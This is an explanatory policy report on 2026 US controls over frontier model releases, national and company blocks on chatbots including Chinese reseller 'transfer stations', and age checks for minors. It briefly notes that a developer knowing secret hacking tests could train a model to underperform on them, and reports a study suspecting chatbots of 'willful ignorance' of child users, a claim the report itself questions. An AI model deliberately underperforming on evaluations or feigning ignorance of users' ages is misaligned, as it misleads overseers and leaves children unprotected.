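Kessler added that a different part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the assessing. Outsiders are unlikely to see its work. Two days before the directive, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the department's model evaluators to stop publishing their findings. The only account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the rest of the government. But strong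 safeguards can still have a weakness, and Anthropic chose which of CAISI's conclusions to pass on.

Some commentators suspected that the government issued the directive because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the directive as a continuation of that dispute. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against this theory, because it held back that company's models too, without having a comparable dispute with it. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but if Politico is right, Anthropic had also received a request first and refused it.

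### Two releases by permission

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Fable 5 stayed unavailable for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if the government cared more about who had the model than about how well its safeguards worked.

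On the same day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the models only to about 20 partners and shared the partners' names with officials. The limit covered all three models, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below the company's highest danger level for hacking because, although it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it did not build a complete working attack by itself.

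OpenAI agreed to the delay, which it called a short-term step towards broader availability, but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems.

The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic trained its new security classifier and promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for testing them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad launch.

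Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was limited to partners for 13. Both restrictions were shorter than the review period in the June order. But they were unplanned, which makes them a bigger problem than their length suggests for a business that has built its product on one of these models.

The government stayed involved after the models returned. In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which organisations could join two early-access programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report and notes that the White House still called participation voluntary.

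### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House then declined to say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the documents. The government handed over 132 pages in September. They revealed very little, according to AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month about further records. The administration nonetheless refused to produce key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

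The June order describes only the framework's hacking tests as classified. The government could publish the rest, such as how to submit a model, how long each step takes and how to contest a decision, without revealing the tests. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew exactly what they were could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of the tasks that worry the NSA most would interest foreign intelligence services.

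The secrecy affects some developers more than others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies have read the framework but most open-source developers have not. A small developer about to publish a model's weights may therefore not know whether the government expects to see the model first, and unlike other developers, it cannot withdraw the release afterwards.

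### Is it licensing?

Critics on the left and right say that the United States now in effect has a licensing system for frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that "voluntary" testing would become compulsory approval.

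Under an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission to act, an official can refuse it, and a company that acts without it is penalized. OpenAI waited for permission in June and got it in July. The penalty became clear at the congressional hearing, when Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This reply is the critics' best evidence because Kessler is the official who would use those tools.

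The comparison with licensing is still imperfect, and in some ways it makes the present system look better than it is. A licensing law would set requirements for every developer above some threshold. In June, companies received the rules one at a time, in private letters. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described this as "No law. No process. No oversight." Some Republicans were uneasy too, and Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that officials had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" because they had dismissed the risks and hired none of the experts they needed.

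The Center for American Progress also worries about deliberate abuse. For example, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. This is a hypothetical, and the center has no evidence that anything like it has happened, but it argues that the public might never find out under the present rules.

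Few of these critics think the government should have no say. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic objected to the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. A more basic objection is that holding back American models may not achieve much. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download and that the commerce secretary cannot recall. A delay gives defenders useful time when a model is well ahead of everything available, but it mostly inconveniences customers when the model is only slightly ahead.

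### What would a statute change?

Anthropic wants Congress to replace the letters with a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes a more specific process, in which the government could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction. The developer could challenge the decision in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Under such a law, Anthropic could have taken the Amazon report before a judge in June. Instead, it had to negotiate with the department that issued the order.

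If Congress passed a statute, federal agencies would usually need many months to turn it into detailed rules, and a developer might release several generations of models in that time. Any emergency power in the statute would rest on a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", which gives officials wide discretion. Stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights would also raise a constitutional difficulty, because American courts very rarely allow the government to forbid a publication in advance.

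Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, opposes a general pause in AI development and proposes a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model. Its five elements are risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and broader measures to control the pace of development.

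The part of the proposal that got the most attention is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Unlike the 30-day review in the June order, this wait restricts what a company does internally, and it is meant to stop AI development from running out of control. It would not by itself keep a model from the public, so the proposed power to block a release matters more for public access. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

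Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to serve themselves, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He had complained in more detail in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks allowed that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

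He has a point about fixed thresholds. Suppose a training run of that size costs $100 million and the price of computation halves every two years. Ten years later the same run would cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford, though their models would be far behind the frontier. Congress could avoid this by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies, so the objection is more a reason to amend the bill than to reject it.

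The broader charge of capture fits Amodei's proposal less well. A company that wanted a law to protect itself would normally ask for a single national standard that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits for firms that comply. Amodei rejects both in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, agrees with him on both points but calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

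Audits and resident evaluators would still cost a start-up proportionally more than Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. They may share his fears, or large companies in general may do well under such a law. The secret framework favours the same companies, though, and gives a start-up no published rule to read or contest.

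Parekh notes in a second article, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to become law.

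## Do national blocks keep people from using a model?

A national block makes a model unavailable in one country, or to people and companies from that country. The American order of June 2026 was an extreme case, because Anthropic could obey it only by switching off two models worldwide. With most blocks, the model keeps running elsewhere, and many people in the blocked country reach it by making their requests appear to come from abroad. In 2023, scientists in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, seem to have used it about twice as much as scientists in countries where OpenAI allowed it.

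Companies impose some national blocks, usually to keep people in a certain country from using their service. Governments impose others on services they object to, often to get the company to change something, and they can succeed even if many of their citizens get around the block.

### Companies that exclude countries

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, but does not explain why others are missing. In mid-2026 the missing places included China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. American sanctions probably explain some of these omissions, but not China's, since American firms sell plenty of other software there.

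According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may suspend anyone who uses its services from an unsupported country, and it blocks payment methods from those countries. These restrictions also affect legitimate customers. An American subscriber may be unable to log in on a business trip to Shanghai and may still get an error message after flying home.

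Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. It already refused companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as RTÉ reported, but some Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. Under this rule, a Singapore games studio owned by a Beijing firm would lose access even if all its programmers were Singaporean. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

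Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, so products built with Claude might serve the Chinese military. Chinese companies could also use distillation to improve their own models and compete with American ones. The second reason is partly commercial, which the company acknowledges fairly openly.

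A rule about ownership is hard to enforce because a customer's email address does not show who owns the company. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relayed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had kept using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts worldwide that broke the rule, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. That month, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

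### Governments that block a service

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, explain that the authority saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train a model. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April, after OpenAI addressed its concerns. Among other changes, the company gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training and began asking new Italian users for their age.

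The same authority acted against the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had told the authority that it was not subject to European privacy law. South Korea halted new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company revised its privacy policy. Australia banned the app only from government devices.

None of these measures stopped a programmer in Rome from running one of DeepSeek's open-weight models. That mattered less because the regulators were mostly worried about personal data going to China, and a copy running in Rome doesn't send any there.

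In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both governments reportedly restored access within weeks, after xAI promised stronger safeguards.

China also restricts access to American models. It is illegal to offer an AI service there without registering it and passing a security assessment. But Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) that the government is not especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models. Qian thinks Anthropic is much more serious about the block than Beijing is.

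More blocks may follow. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that China's commerce ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) reports that the White House was considering a ban on businesses using Chinese models. China could enforce its limits only on models that its companies have not yet published. An American ban would be more likely to work on large companies, which have auditors and lawyers, than on a programmer working alone.

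### ChatGPT in scientific papers

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), the most careful measurement of a company's block, looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. At the time, a new ChatGPT user needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. If those checks worked, papers from China, Russia and Iran should have contained little text written by ChatGPT.

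The researchers built a classifier to detect such text. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained the classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. The classifier averaged estimates from four standard statistical methods and flagged an abstract if the average chance of ChatGPT's involvement was above 50%.

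The classifier was more accurate than two widely used commercial detectors on abstracts it had not seen. It also did better than they did on a set that included 70 published papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. However, it wrongly flagged between 2.0% and 4.5% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, depending on the preprint server and the group of countries.

By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of all abstracts, including 22.29% of those from China and 11.07% of those from countries with legal access. When Bao and colleagues compared papers from the same months and similar fields, use in restricted countries was 7.9 percentage points higher on the servers for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China,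 so the result provides little evidence about use in Russia or Iran.

Chinese scientists may have more reason to use ChatGPT because they have to publish in a foreign language, and they might have used it even more without the block. To test this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI prohibited it.

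That comparison helps, but it can't establish how much use the block prevented, because we don't know how much Chinese scientists would have used the tool without it. They may be under more pressure to publish than Korean scientists, or may more often work in laboratories where everyone already uses the tool. The study does show a great deal of use despite the block.

Some of the text may also have come from other chatbots, so the researchers looked separately at the period before 6 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. They found no significant difference between restricted and permitted countries in that period, but this result deserves little weight.

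In those months the classifier flagged about 2.6% of abstracts from permitted countries on the biology and medicine servers, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed, so real use was probably below 1%. Even a perfect block would have made a difference too small for the study to detect.

The later gap is harder to dismiss. It appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major legal chatbot in China, to the general public at the end of August 2023. But the classifier covered only abstracts, so it would have missed scientists in permitted countries who used ChatGPT for other tasks. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around a block, and polishing an abstract takes only a few requests, while someone who needs a model all day depends much more on a reliable connection.

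The results are also old. OpenAI took further steps against users in unsupported countries in July 2024, and in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. No one seems to have repeated the measurement under these stricter checks.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban created a natural experiment because it began suddenly and did not apply to neighbouring countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky, economists at Monash University, used it to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action, so they could compare Italians with other Europeans before and after the ban. They analysed the ban twice and came to very different conclusions.

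| | First analysis, April 2023 | Later analysis, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | More than 8,000 | More than 36,000 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Whether a programmer released a finished version of some software that day | Whether a programmer did any of several kinds of coding work that day, and how often project owners accepted their changes |
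| Working days after the ban | Two, then three more | Four |
| Main finding | Releases fell by about 50% for two days, then recovered | No systematic effect on experienced programmers, and more and better work from less experienced ones |

The 50% fall reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is in releases, which are rare. About 24 in 1,000 programmers made one on a given day, and the ban apparently cut this to about 12. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

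The main table of that first analysis contains 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four measures, two groups of programmers and two periods. Only the fall in releases was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the ban had no effect, chance would produce about 0.8 significant results on average. The fall in releases may have been real, but it could easily have been due to chance.

In the later analysis, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some coding work in the first two business days of the ban, and the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks, but their overall output did not change systematically. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

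This second result is more reliable because the sample is larger and some of the gains among less experienced programmers remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. But it has weaknesses too. The economists judged experience by the age of a GitHub account, so an experienced programmer who joined in 2018 counted as inexperienced. GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, also stayed available throughout the ban.

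This reversal is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of a block's effect. The same economists studied the same ban on the same website, and they found a loss at first, then a gain when they chose different people and measures. We can learn little about a ban today from either analysis, because coding models have improved enormously since 2023. A ban now would probably deprive beginners of more help and spare them fewer of the model's mistakes.

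Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. WashU describes a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues that found shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did 8.7% worse than similar European shares during the month. That is a large gap, given that people could get around the ban within minutes. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or something else may have hurt these firms that month. Share prices reflect expectations, so the gap does not show that the firms produced less.

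Both GitHub analyses found signs that people evaded the block. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a person's internet traffic through another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Neither analysis could count how many people used these tools to reach ChatGPT or how many gave up.

### The resale market for Claude

Newer evidence on company blocks comes from China, where businesses have emerged to resell access to Claude and other American models. Local developers call them "transfer stations". A customer pays in yuan and sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them to the American company through an account registered abroad and returns the answers.

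Resellers operate fairly openly. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and that its count later passed 80,000.

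Those figures count servers, not people. Team Cymru examined one group of 304 servers and found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to them, or about 13 per server. At that rate, about a million addresses would have connected to 80,000 servers. This is a very rough guess, because the group may not be typical and a whole office can share one address.

Buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that Chinese researchers submit many papers to the big AI conferences, yet cannot officially use the models those papers often study. Low prices also attract buyers. Qian found resellers charging as little as 10% of the official rate. They cut prices partly by splitting flat-rate subscriptions among many customers, and some use accounts paid for with stolen cards.

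Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 resellers and found that many secretly substituted a different model for the one they advertised. On a medical test, models sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the official version scored about 84%. A customer who pays for Claude may be getting a cheap Chinese model without knowing it, in which case the block has worked. The number of servers so overstates how much access people in China have to American models.

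Resellers also put users' privacy at risk, since they can read and keep everything that passes through their servers. For programmers, this may include their employer's source code, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* notes. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers offered cheap access mainly to collect these records and sell them, though Qian could not verify how common this is. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some services stored customers' data without adequate encryption, so others could steal or sell it, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026).

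Resale also weakens the American companies' safeguards. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and server but has no direct way to tell which customer typed a request. Suppose 50 people share an account and one is trying to build a weapon. Classifiers can still block that person's individual requests. But a reviewer reading the account's history would see 50 people's work mixed together, and the dangerous user's other requests may have gone through other accounts. If Anthropic closes the account, the reseller can replace it within hours, and the customer may not notice.

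Attackers have used resold access for this reason. AI developers have too, according to a September 2026 advisory on distillation from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, and say Chinese companies used transfer stations to get past the geographic limits. Team Cymru could not confirm this from its own data, which showed how much traffic passed through the servers but not what it contained.

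### What a leaky block can still do

Defenders of blocks can reply that a block is worth having even if some people can get around it. Research on digital piracy gives this argument some support. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that bans rarely end piracy but may make it inconvenient enough to deter casual users.

People in China no longer pay more to get around the block, since resellers undercut Anthropic's prices. But they risk getting a fake model, having their secrets leaked, or relying on a service that suddenly shuts down. A bank would probably find those risks unacceptable, while a student might not care. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers, so a block probably reduces use at large companies more than at home. It therefore mostly deters cautious people and firms with a reputation to lose, who were never the most likely to misuse a model.

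The block may even make the remaining users harder to supervise. If Anthropic sold directly to Chinese customers, an honest programmer in Shenzhen would have her own account and history. Now she shares a reseller's account with strangers, and her ordinary requests help hide theirs. But if Anthropic sold directly, it would be openly serving companies that it believes the Chinese state can command, and it might be unable to tell which of them were working for the military.

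Blocks might work better against distillation than against a single dangerous question, because distillation takes far more requests. But developers can spread those requests across many accounts. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic did find the accounts, and the ban gave it grounds to close them.

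Governments could also act against the resellers. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government has the tools to do this. Team Cymru has given the addresses it found to the AI companies, which can now block traffic from them. These measures would raise the resellers' costs, but the trade is spread over many small businesses, and the servers in Team Cymru's first count were on 457 networks. Shutting it down would probably require help from the Chinese government, which has shown more concern about Chinese data leaking out than about American models coming in.

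Blocks have worked better when a government uses them to bargain. Italy's block on ChatGPT could succeed without keeping every Italian out, as long as OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back. Within a month, the company had changed how it treated their data. South Korea got a new privacy policy from DeepSeek in a little over two months, although people who already had the app could keep using it. This works only if the company values the market and the government asks for something the company can deliver. Anthropic's ban can't be used to bargain in this way, because a Chinese company cannot change who owns it as easily as OpenAI can add a form to its website.

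## Can age checks protect minors who use chatbots?

A company can use internet addresses to help block a country, but it has no comparable signal of a user's age. Many chatbot users are young. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the United States had used a chatbot or AI companion, as OPB reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The biggest chatbot companies bar children under 13, though Google allows them with a parent's consent, so many of these children were probably using services that officially exclude them.

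People in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to turn to chatbots. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few could have relied on AI as their only friend.

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, lists sexually explicit content, emotional manipulation, grooming, addiction and self-harm among the dangers chatbots pose to children. Some families have sued chatbot companies over a child's death. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Cases like hers are why so many legislators want to act, though we can't tell from one case how often chatbots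 contribute to such deaths.

Most of these harms fall on the young user, so they do not involve misuse, and a safety classifier that looks for dangerous requests may not flag them. A question about eating 1,000 calories a day needs a different response for a 13-year-old girl than for a 45-year-old man whose doctor has put him on a diet. To respond differently, the company needs some idea of the user's age.

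### Four ways to establish an age

The oldest method is self-declaration, in which the service asks for a date of birth and admits anyone whose answer meets the minimum age. This costs almost nothing and collects little information, but a child can get past it by typing an earlier year.

With behavioural prediction, a classifier estimates a user's age from their behaviour, such as the subjects they raise and the times they use the chatbot. The user does not have to do anything. However, the classifier needs a history of use, so it has the least evidence about new accounts. It may also mistake an adult for a minor, such as a maths teacher who spends her evenings asking about homework for 14-year-olds.

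For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then usually takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. Some services skip the document and estimate age from the face alone. This works well enough to tell an 8-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Teenagers can also use an older brother's licence or have him complete the check for them.

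The newest method moves the age check to the phone. A parent setting up a child's phone enters the child's age, and the operating system or app store then sends each app the user's age group, such as under 13, without a name or birthday. But parents can enter the wrong age, siblings share tablets, and a child can open a chatbot in a library computer's browser.

This last method is also being introduced slowly. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes state laws that require operating systems to ask for users' ages. One of these laws gives companies until January 2029 to ask the owners of devices already in use. Other states went further and required a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that states have kept enacting laws on app stores, website design and social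 media, but that those laws have been delayed.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company said that its model considers how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they gave. When the model judges that an account probably belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT restricts several kinds of content:

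- graphic violence and depictions of self-harm
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- viral challenges that could encourage dangerous behaviour
- material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards

The teenager can still use ChatGPT for homework, programming and most other things. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may notify them if its systems detect signs of acute distress.

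OpenAI predicts users' ages and applies its restrictions for minors when it is unsure. An adult can get the restrictions removed by taking a selfie for Persona, a company that checks identities. Most people don't need this more intrusive check, which is only for those who dispute the prediction.

How well age prediction works depends on its error rates, but *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age checks in chatbots, notes that OpenAI disclosed few details of its method. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors, and its predictor catches 90% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

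Making it easier for adults to correct a mistaken age estimate usually also makes it easier for teenagers to pass as adults. Suppose that 80% of the misjudged adults prove their age with a selfie, leaving only 9,000 restricted. If 5% of the flagged minors pass the same check with somebody else's face, another 4,500 minors receive the adult version, which raises the total number of minors using it to 14,500.

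The alternative is to make everyone prove their age. In this example, 900,000 adults would have to show their face or a document, 20 times as many as with prediction. A strict check would probably catch many of the 10,000 minors whom the predictor missed. Whether that justifies checking every adult depends partly on how old those minors are. A predictor probably makes most of its mistakes with people close to 18, and mistaking a boy of 17 years and 10 months for an adult does much less harm than mistaking a girl of 11 for one.

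### What happens when a child tells a chatbot their age?

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could work out a user's age from the conversation, and whether they would then act on it. The tests took place in December 2025 and January 2026.

No public collection of children's conversations with chatbots existed, so the researchers wrote their own prompts as children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 might, with spelling to match. Some prompts stated an age, a birthday or a school year. Others only hinted at the child's age by mentioning a television programme, a video game or homework. For comparison, the researchers also wrote prompts for teenagers and adults, on topics such as college applications and salary negotiations.

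A script controlled the mouse and keyboard as a person would. It opened a private browser window without logging in, typed a prompt, and asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. It ended by asking for a short poem about dogs, to check that the chatbot was still answering. In longer conversations, the script gave all the hints and then all the plain statements, asking for a new guess each time. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments, 720 of them with a pretend child.

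The table gives the share of guesses that correctly put the child under 13.

| Child's age | After a single hint | After six hints | After a single plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |

The chatbots nearly always recognised a child who stated their age. They did much worse when the child only gave hints, especially with the 11-year-old, whom they recognised in only one of 15 conversations after six hints. An 11-year-old who wants to stay on a service will not state her age, so this is a bad sign for any age check that relies on what children talk about.

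Identifying a user as a child made almost no difference to how the chatbots responded. None of the five chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments, although their companies' policies bar children under 13. In two experiments the chatbot suggested keeping a trusted adult involved but did not mention a parent's permission to use the service.

The researchers suspect "willful ignorance", meaning that the chatbots can recognise children but avoid saying so. They point out that the chatbots placed teenagers and adults in the right age group almost 80% of the time from a single hint. In one conversation, ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 5, then put the user's age at 16 in the next message.

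The comparison with adults is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot that assumes every user is an adult will be right about every adult. A request for one short fact about the Earth could also easily come from a parent or teacher. The jump from 5 to 16 is harder to explain, though language models make erratic mistakes. The chatbots failed to act even when the child had typed "i am 5", so that failure can be explained without assuming they were hiding anything.

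American law gives companies a reason not to check users' ages, because a company that checks may take on duties that a competitor avoids by not checking. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but a general-audience service has this duty only if the company has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance says that a child stating their age can give a company actual knowledge in some circumstances. Some states also treat a company as having knowledge if it deliberately ignores signs that a user is a child.

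A child could use all five chatbots in the study without logging in, and a block would last only until the child opened a new window. OpenAI's age prediction leaves this gap open because it relies on an account's history. The researchers had no such history, so the study does not measure how well the system works. They did build a trial chatbot with its own age gate, which shows that acting on a stated age is technically feasible. If companies did this routinely, though, children would soon learn not to mention their age, just as they learned to type a false birthday.

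### Bans and safer versions

Lawmakers can require companies to keep minors out or to give them a safer version. A safer version can work with a less accurate age check. If the check wrongly classifies a 30-year-old as 16, a ban locks him out until he proves his age, while a safer version only restricts some of what he can do, which he may never notice.

Legislators in 37 US states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The table compares two American approaches with an Italian law.

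| Law | Status | What it does about minors | How a company must establish age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, United States | Senate bill, approved by committee in April 2026 | Bans under-18s from AI companions | Identity documents, bank or device records, or another method that gives reasonable certainty |
| SB 243, California | Signed in October 2025 | Requires reminders, breaks and limits on sexual material | No check required, since the duties for minors apply when the company knows that a user is one |
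| Law 132/2025, Italy | In force since October 2025 | Requires a parent's consent for under-14s to use AI | The law names no particular method |

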